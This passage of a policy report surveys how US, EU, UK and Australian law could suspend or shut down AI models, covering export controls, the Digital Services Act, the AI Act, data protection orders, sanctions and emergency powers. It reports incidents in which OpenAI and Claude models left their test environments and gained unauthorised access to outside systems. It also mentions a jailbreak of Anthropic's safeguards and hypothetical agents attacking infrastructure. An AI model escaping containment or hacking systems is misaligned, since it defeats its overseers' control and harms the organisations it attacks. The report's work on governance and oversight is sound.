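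This theory avoids the problem that the model never leaves its server, but Harvard Law Review raises two objections. First, the letter named the two models but did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items those answers would help build. Second, an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a user might obtain, and BIS has said that this is not a release.

Rozenshtein also sees a gap between his theory and the order. Most answers contain nothing that export law controls, so a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute. An order to block certain kinds of answers would have been easier to defend, although it might have taken longer to design and test.

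Commerce could avoid some of these problems by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and place models with those features in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. Commerce would still have to explain why using a model remotely counts as an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

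The *Remote Access Security Act*, a US House bill, would settle much of the argument about remote access. It would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced US chips that they are barred from buying, but the wording is broad enough to cover other items.

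Critics of the Anthropic order point to the bill as evidence that Commerce does not already have this power. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely to train AI models. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

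The bill would not immediately create a power to shut down models. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items and users they cover. The government would also need to show that an AI model is an item subject to export law, because the bill regulates access to such items but does not add models to the list. Commerce would have to inform congressional committees of planned rules but would not need their approval.

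The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and in March it was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee. Five days after the Anthropic order, Lawler's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) proposed attaching the bill's text to a larger bill. On June 25, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill, which was still pending at the end of that month. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

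### A customer goes to court

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so the lawsuit came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and used Fable 5 to build and run it. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23, Legion sued the federal government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek a temporary order against enforcement. In its complaint, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

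Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also relies on IEEPA's exception for informational materials. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Legion therefore probably has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

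No court is known to have ruled on the case. Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which left no restriction for a judge to suspend. The government can now argue that the dispute is moot, meaning that a ruling would have no practical effect. Legion can reply that Commerce could send a similar letter and withdraw it before a court has time to rule. US courts sometimes hear moot cases when the dispute is likely to recur between the same parties.

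The TikTok and WeChat plaintiffs could go to court before the restrictions took effect, but Anthropic's customers learned of the June order when the models stopped working. The order ended after 18 days without a test of its legality. Members of Congress questioned it. The June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) said the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export control powers.

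### Why the order worked on Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order was unusually easy to apply because Anthropic is an American company with a known address and controlled access to both models. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. The shutdown still came about a day after Amazon's first call, because officials began by trying to persuade the company to act voluntarily.

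An operator willing to break the law could have kept the models running. Ignoring an is-informed letter can lead to penalties, but the letter does not disconnect servers, so the government would have needed a separate power to shut them down. The prospect of prosecution may also do little to deter an operator who is anonymous or has no staff or assets in the United States.

The letter imposed its requirement only on Anthropic, so it would not have covered a copy run by another party. If someone had stolen the weights and run them on rented machines, BIS would have had to find the cloud company and send it a separate letter. The cloud company could then have cited the opinion that treated the customer, rather than the company supplying the computing, as the exporter (BIS, 2009).

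A company that fully complied with an export control might not have to switch its model off. The June order restricted foreigners' access, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide because it could not separate foreigners from Americans. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have continued serving Americans. Its American employees could also have kept running the model internally, so the order would do little about a system that was dangerous wherever it ran.

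Open-weight models would be even harder to control this way because the export regulations exclude software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic might have been able to use this exception for its hosted models, according to Harvard Law Review. A developer whose model anyone can download would have a stronger claim to it. The administration's voluntary framework for new models, which it completed in August but did not publish, also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

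## What can European regulators suspend, and how fast?

European regulators can order an AI service off the EU market, but the EU's two main digital laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, usually require votes, hearings or investigations first. Neither law has a close equivalent of the is-informed letter that took two Anthropic models offline in an evening. Two of Europe's quickest cutoffs came under other laws. In 2023, ChatGPT went offline in Italy a day after the data protection authority issued an order, and in 2022, EU governments banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik within three days of announcing the plan.

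### Emergency tools in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) gives regulators several tools for urgent cases. The Commission's own powers mostly cover *very large* online platforms and search engines, which it has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The table shows who must agree to each measure and the time limits that apply.

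| Measure | Who must agree | Services covered | Steps and waiting time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis decision (Article 36) | A majority of national regulators, then the Commission | Very large platforms and search engines | Regulators vote within 48 hours of a request | Up to three months, extendable by up to three more |
| Interim measure (Article 70) | The Commission | Very large platforms and search engines | Commission must have opened proceedings; no fixed wait | Set in the decision; renewable |
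| Restriction of access (Article 51(3)) | A national regulator, then a court | Any online intermediary that the regulator supervises | Action plan from the company, then at least two weeks for comments | Four weeks; renewable if the court allows |
| Restriction of access at the Commission's request (Article 82) | The Commission, a national regulator and a court | Very large platforms and search engines | At least 14 working days for comments before the request | Four weeks; renewable if the court allows |

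A *crisis* under Article 36 means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A large cyberattack by an AI system could qualify. The Commission can act only after a board of national regulators recommends it. It can then require a company to find out whether its service contributes to the threat and to apply "specific, effective and proportionate measures" against it, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

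The company chooses which measures to take under Article 36. It might change its algorithms, moderate content more strictly or suspend a feature. The Commission can tell the company to reconsider if the result is inadequate, but cannot use Article 36 to require a complete shutdown.

Article 70 is better suited to a cutoff because the Commission itself decides what the company must do. The Commission needs initial evidence that the company has broken the DSA and an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. In an AI emergency, the second condition could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it might not cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, because most of the people harmed would never have used the agent. A company that ignores an interim measure risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

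The threat of an interim measure can be enough to get a service suspended. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded people for watching videos. On April 22 the Commission opened proceedings, announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU, and gave TikTok two days to respond. TikTok suspended the programme on April 24. It later promised to withdraw the programme permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August. The Commission could move quickly because the suspected breach was simple. TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. Proving that an AI model is dangerous would usually take longer.

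Restricting access through a court is the DSA's last resort. The regulator must have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm that no other law can prevent. The breach must also involve a criminal offence that threatens someone's life or safety. For many large technology companies, the regulator would be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. If the Commission starts the process, almost three weeks pass before its request reaches the national regulator.

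National regulators have a quicker option for smaller services. They can adopt interim measures to avoid a risk of serious harm, or ask a court to do so, without first exhausting their other powers.

### ChatGPT's designation

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). It was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

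The additional duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* puts it in January 2027. Article 36, which contains the crisis mechanism, is among these duties, so the Commission could not yet use it against ChatGPT in early December.

The designation covers ChatGPT as a service that people use to find information. It does not obviously cover the same OpenAI models when other businesses use them through an API. If the small firm's customer-service chatbot used one of those models, a DSA order against ChatGPT would probably leave the chatbot running. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the following months to answer many of the questions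 the designation raises.

### Asking a developer to withdraw a model

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many tasks and power many products. The Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, through its AI Office, and has been able to do so since August 2, 2026.

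Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it.

A case can go through four steps:

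1. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
2. It evaluates the model under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult a board of national representatives first, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It requests measures under Article 93. It may ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
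4. It may fine a developer that refuses. The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law sets no overall timetable for these steps. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting measures, but does not have to. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the preamble's statement that model developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general product enforcement rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

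On paper, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model on the day it learned of the danger. It may not need to evaluate the model first, because the European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it can request withdrawal. A developer could object that withdrawal, the harsher measure, must require at least as much evidence, especially since any request must be "necessary and appropriate".

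Article 93 of the AI Act expressly lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and the main sanction for refusing is a fine. Lawyers disagree about how strong this power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers go no further than fines. His first point is too strong given the power to request restrictions, but his second is close to the truth.

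Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million. That gives an established company a strong reason to comply, but the fine would come after the emergency and would not stop the model.

### Who can stop the finished product

An *AI system* is the finished product, such as a chatbot with its interface. If the small firm built its chatbot on another company's model, a national *market surveillance authority*, which checks whether products are safe and lawful, would normally supervise the chatbot. The Commission would supervise the model.

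Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority evaluates any AI system that it has good reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or much sooner if the authority chooses.

If the company does not do enough, the authority takes provisional measures, which can include banning the system from its national market, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright. The ban applies in the meantime. The evaluation is the least predictable part because it has no deadline.

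An authority may also struggle to find a breach. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed the start of the Act's detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities must rely mainly on the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules, which cover few of the ways an AI system might become dangerous.

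The same regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, gave the AI Office in Brussels sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities keep authority over some of these systems, including those used in critical infrastructure and by the police. A national authority that wants action against ChatGPT must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

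The Office has two possible routes. In an ordinary case, it opens an investigation, sends the company preliminary findings and then adopts a decision that gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply. The general product rules offer a faster route, because they let authorities order a withdrawal or recall as a corrective measure and, in urgent cases, skip the advance hearing.

According to the amending regulation's preamble, the Office may use these corrective powers but may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. A company facing an immediate shutdown would probably argue that the Office had avoided those limits.

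The Office must notify the affected national authorities before withdrawing a system, whichever route it chooses. It can enforce a corrective order with daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These penalties put more pressure on a company during an emergency than a single fine imposed months later.

If nothing else will remove a serious risk, the general product rules also let the Office order the removal of online content or the display of a warning. If the recipient ignores that order, the Office can require other online service providers to restrict access to the website or app.

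### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The AI Act's first major test concerns incidents that occurred while developers were evaluating their models. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

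The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its enforcement powers began on August 2. By early September, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. Another incident involving OpenAI's models, which affected a German website, had also come to light by then.

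OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office considered the documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office then sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

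On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On that schedule, the investigations would start about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission was examining incidents that had already ended, and it might act faster during an ongoing attack.

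### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was still testing the models and had not released them, so some lawyers think the incident falls outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission could not fine OpenAI for the incident or order changes to the tests.

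The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face took place outside a laboratory, but a model that unexpectedly leaves a closed environment does not fit that definition well, because its developer had not meant to test it outside that environment.

The Commission has suggested another way around the exemption. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This view has some support in the Act's preamble, which says the duties on models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to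 build its commercial products, or whose model breaks into other people's computers, may not meet those conditions.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers should update the Act if the exemption covers such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argued that the law already applies once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

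The Commission may have a stronger argument if it focuses on the developers' risk assessments. Stanciuc reports that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. A company with such a model already on the market clearly has this duty for that model, but it can still argue that the duty does not extend to a different, unreleased one.

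The dispute also affects what the Commission could stop. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model under Article 93 makes sense when customers can use it. If the dangerous model has never left the developer's laboratory, there is nothing to withdraw. The Commission would first have to establish that the Act applied, then ask for measures to reduce the risk, such as better containment or a pause in testing.

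### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data protection law has stopped a chatbot much faster. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot can hardly operate under such a ban, since its users' accounts and conversations contain personal data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people how it used their data, had no legal basis for using so much of it in training, and did not check users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, leaving the board to ratify it later.

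The order immediately barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked Italian users on March 31. In April the Garante set out the changes it wanted, including better privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI made a first set of them and restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, four weeks after blocking it.

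A similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had less effect. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

By then the DeepSeek app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but the website reportedly stayed accessible from Italy after the order. The Garante had acted as quickly as it did against OpenAI, but it addressed its order to companies that denied its authority, and it did not tell Italian internet providers to block the site.

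Italy's data protection authority would now find it harder to repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT. OpenAI had no European headquarters then, so each national authority could act against it independently. Since February 2024, an Irish subsidiary has provided ChatGPT in Europe, which makes Ireland's data protection authority the lead regulator. Other authorities can still order urgent measures within their own countries, but only for up to three months.

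Data protection law is also an indirect way to deal with a dangerous AI system. An AI agent that breaks into computers will probably process somebody's personal data unlawfully, which could give an authority grounds to act. If a company handled personal data lawfully, an authority would find it harder to justify banning its model on the grounds that it might help someone build a weapon.

### The ban on RT and Sputnik

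The EU used sanctions for its fastest action against major media services. On February 27, 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would ban RT and Sputnik. The Council adopted the ban on March 1, and it took effect the next day.

The ban forbade companies in the EU to broadcast the outlets' content or help others do so, and expressly covered cable, satellite, internet access providers, video-sharing platforms and apps. Unlike the Garante's order against DeepSeek, it bound many companies within the EU's reach, so it did not depend on the broadcasters' cooperation.

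RT France challenged the ban at the EU's General Court. On March 30, 2022, the court's president refused to suspend the ban, and on July 27 the court ruled on the full case and upheld it in *RT France v Council*. RT France had complained that the Council never heard its side, but the judges accepted that the war and the need for speed justified acting without a hearing.

They also found the restriction on free expression proportionate. RT France was under Russian state control and had supported the invasion in its coverage. The ban was temporary and reversible, and it did not stop the company from doing other work in the EU, such as research and interviews.

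The judgment would help the Council defend an urgent ban on an AI service that a hostile government was using against Europe. It would be less useful if a European or American developer had lost control of its model, because EU sanctions must serve the Union's foreign and security policy, and the court's reasoning relied heavily on the war and on Russia's control of the broadcaster. The 27 governments would also have to agree as quickly as they did in the first week of the invasion.

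## Which national emergency powers reach networks and data centres?

In many countries a single minister or president can order a network to close, often without asking a court, whereas the EU needed the agreement of 27 governments to ban RT and Sputnik. Most of these national powers suit a whole region or network better than a single building. Australia's law is the most precise because it lets officials direct what happens to a particular computer. The main US power over communications dates from the telegraph era, and no court has decided whether it covers a cloud data centre.

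The table sets out the five parts of each power. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Ofcom is the UK's communications regulator.

| Power | Trigger | Decision-maker | Addressee | Action | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: section 606, wire | War or threat of war | President | Owners of wire facilities | Closure or government control | Courts, which have deferred heavily |
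| US: section 606, radio | War, disaster or other national emergency | President | Radio station operators | Closure or government control | Courts, which have deferred heavily |
| US: Defense Production Act, Title I | National defence need | President | Suppliers | Priority for government orders; allocation of supplies | Courts |
| US: CISA emergency directive | Substantial threat to a federal agency's systems | Homeland Security, through CISA | Civilian federal agencies | Any lawful step, including disconnection | None specified |
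| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | King in Council, or a senior minister | Anyone the regulations name | Almost any proportionate measure | Parliament within seven days; courts |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Breach of the Act and risk of harm | Court, at Ofcom's request | Payment and advertising firms, internet providers, app stores | Withdrawal of support or access | Courts |
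| Australia: Part 3A | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | Home affairs minister | Owner or operator | Specified acts, or direct government intervention | Limited court review |
| India: telecom suspension rules | Public emergency or public safety | National or state home secretary | Telecom operators | Suspension in a defined area for up to 15 days | Committee; courts |
| India: section 69A | Security, public order and similar grounds | IT ministry's secretary, in an emergency | Any online intermediary | Blocking of public access | Committee within 48 hours; courts |
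| China: Cybersecurity Law | National security, public order or a major incident | State Council | Not specified | Temporary limits on communications in a region | None specified |

### Section 606 and the "kill switch" argument

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934, codified as section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, lets the President close communications facilities or put them under government control. The President may close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. To close a wire facility, the President must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. In either case, the government can also remove the equipment.

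Section 606 gives the President power over radio in a wider range of emergencies than over wire communication. Mobile phones use radio, but large data centres connect through fibre-optic cables, and the Act's definition of wire communication includes transmission by cable. If a US company lost control of its own model, the President could call it a national emergency but would struggle to call it a threat of war. The government could then close mobile phone masts under section 606, but the data centre would stay online. The wire power would fit better if a hostile state were using an AI system to attack the United States.

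A court might not examine the President's reasons closely. The Act does not define "war", and in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919) the Supreme Court declined to review whether a President had abused a similar power over telephone lines. *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes the case law as extremely deferential but notes that most of it is over a century old. However, the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 shows that judges will now reject some emergency measures that go beyond a statute's text.

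Whether the section covers the internet became a political question in 2010. Critics said that a cybersecurity bill sponsored by Senator Joseph Lieberman would give the President an internet "kill switch". Lieberman replied, in a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that the 1934 Act already "arguably" let the President shut down much of the country's communications. The committee wrote in its report on the bill that the President could shut a network down but might not be able to order a lesser step, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, quotes this passage and urges Congress to define and limit the power.

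The text gives some support to Lieberman's view. The definition of wire communication covers facilities and services "incidental to" a transmission, and the closure power applies to "any" such facility. That power does not depend on whether an internet provider counts as a "carrier", a term that matters for the President's separate wartime power to give some communications priority. Opderbeck points out that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) strengthened the argument for presidential control by claiming authority over internet providers to impose net neutrality, the rule that they must treat all traffic alike. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest version of that rule in January 2025, which weakens this part of the argument.

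However, Congress added the wire power in January 1942 with telephones and telegraphs in mind. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, who served on the FCC, as saying that nobody had directly applied the section to the internet. A data centre is also a harder case than a telephone exchange, because most of its equipment computes and stores data. The room where outside cables enter the building is probably a facility for wire communication, but the racks of AI chips probably are not.

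The President could therefore have a fair argument for cutting one data centre's cables, but the AI system inside would keep running. The section offers much less support for ordering a cloud company to suspend only one account, the kind of lesser step the Senate committee doubted.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a President could use the wartime priority power to degrade hostile platforms, or the data centres behind them, by putting other traffic first. Slowing traffic would do little against an AI system that needs only a little bandwidth to send its instructions.

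Notes in the U.S. Code suggest that a President has invoked these powers. They list an executive order on the use and control of radio stations, issued on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Truman revoked it in 1947. However, JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, states that no President has ever invoked the powers. His claim that the President needs no approval from Congress is better supported.

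The existing limits are weak. Section 606 lets Congress end a wire closure early by a resolution that the President does not sign, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision probably makes such a resolution unenforceable. The section requires the government to compensate owners when it uses or controls their facilities, but not when it only closes them. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, describes a bill that would have required an imminent and specific threat, the least restrictive measure available, and notice to congressional leaders within 12 hours. The text of section 606 that the Government Publishing Office certified in September 2024 contains none of these conditions.

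### Why the Defense Production Act is a poor off switch

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is mainly a way to get things made. Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest DPA funding was for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

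In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic to get more access to Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, finds that the government can clearly require a company to fill government orders for an existing product first. Its power to demand a product that a company does not make is much less certain, and by default a company may reject an order for a service it does not perform.

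The best argument for a shutdown relies on the President's power to allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. A government lawyer could argue that this includes assigning all of a data centre's capacity to defence work, leaving none for a dangerous model. But the government has barely used the power since the Korean War, and Rozenshtein expects courts to be sceptical of broad claims based on ambiguous wording.

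Before using Title I of the Act to control supplies, the President must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that advanced AI chips meet this test and that the government could claim priority over other buyers to build a public cloud. If so, a very large priority order could force a provider to remove other customers from its machines. But the order would not forbid the provider from running the dangerous model, and the provider might make room by removing other customers instead.

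The original Act also gave the government a more direct power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers are also temporary. They lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and a stopgap funding law extended them only until December 11, 2026, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

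### Why CISA can disconnect only federal systems

CISA can act much faster, but only within the government. On the night of December 13, 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion network software, it issued an emergency directive telling civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions. They had to report by noon the next day that they had done so.

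The directive did not bind the thousands of private companies that used the same software. CISA could only urge them to follow it. These directives are issued under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which authorises orders to the head of a federal agency. These orders cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but not the main military and intelligence systems. In an AI emergency, CISA could probably get civilian agencies to stop using a hosted model within a day, but the model would stay online for everyone else.

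### Broad regulations and narrow court orders in the UK

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary law in an emergency. Emergencies include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare through loss of life, damage to property, or disruption of communications, energy supplies or health services. An AI system's attack on the electricity grid would qualify. The Act also covers emergencies that are about to occur, so ministers could act before a blackout.

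The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if arranging this would cause serious delay. Three conditions apply:

- The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of the emergency.
- The need must be urgent.
- Existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak to deal with the problem.

Regulations under the British law can prohibit specified activities, allow the confiscation or destruction of property, and let officials give directions orally. In principle, a minister could make regulations that let an official telephone a data centre and order it to switch off particular machines. No US power in the table allows such a precise order to a private company, and the British law does not require a foreign connection.

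The main legal argument would be over whether each measure is in proportion to the part of the emergency it addresses, as the law requires. Regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Courts can quash them for violating human rights. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months, which may not deter an operator determined to continue.

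Ministers have been reluctant to use the Act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they instead asked Parliament for a separate law, the Coronavirus Act 2020. Unless regulations are drafted in advance, officials would have to write them during the emergency, when time is short.

A narrower power, in section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, lets a minister require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a communications network or service to protect public safety, public health or national security. The company can usually make its case afterwards. A minister could use this power to have a network that serves a data centre disconnected, but it was written for communications companies and does not clearly cover the computing inside. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would give ministers a separate power to direct regulated companies, including operators of large data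 centres.

If a service breaks the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can ask a court for a *service restriction order*, which makes companies such as payment processors and advertisers stop supporting the service. If that would not be enough, Ofcom can ask for an *access restriction order* against internet providers or app stores. The court can make an interim order when a breach is likely and the risk of harm is too high to wait, and Ofcom can apply without notifying the service if it explains why.

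These orders are well suited to cutting British users off from one service, but they leave its servers running and apply only to services that fall under the Act. As passed in 2023, the Act covered search services, pornography sites and services that let users share content with one another. It would not have covered the small firm's customer-service chatbot, which answers one customer at a time from the firm's own documents.

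### Australia's power to step in

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in 2021, comes closest to a purpose-built power over computers. Suppose an AI agent on rented servers in Sydney is breaking into an electricity company's control system. The home affairs minister can authorise three kinds of response:

1. An order to provide information about the incident.
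2. An *action direction*, which orders a company to do or stop doing a specified thing.
3. An *intervention request*, under which the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, acts on the computers itself.

The incident must have affected a critical infrastructure asset or be likely to do so. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security, and it must be the case that no other regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response. For an action direction, the minister must also find that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. The direction must be proportionate and technically feasible.

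The data centre in this example may be subject to directions even though it is the source of the attack. Once an incident affects one critical asset, the minister can authorise directions about other assets in the sectors the Act covers, including data storage and processing. A direction could require the operator to disconnect only the rented servers. Someone who disobeys faces up to two years in prison.

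Intervention requires the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, and a finding that an action direction would not work. The agency may then change or delete programs, disconnect a computer from its network or remove it from the building. It may not attack the people responsible for the incident. The government must normally consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of intervening. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

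Industry groups objected to the intervention power before Parliament passed it. Technology companies warned that officials unfamiliar with a complex cloud network could damage it and harm other customers. Officials must turn to the operator first, which partly addresses this objection, but an operator that refuses to help may be the only one who knows how the system works.

In 2024 Parliament extended the information and action powers to hazards other than cyberattacks, but direct intervention still requires a cyber incident. Every power in Part 3A also requires an effect on critical infrastructure. An AI model that helped a customer design a weapon might endanger the country without disrupting any asset the Act protects.

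### Regional cutoffs and blocked apps in India and China

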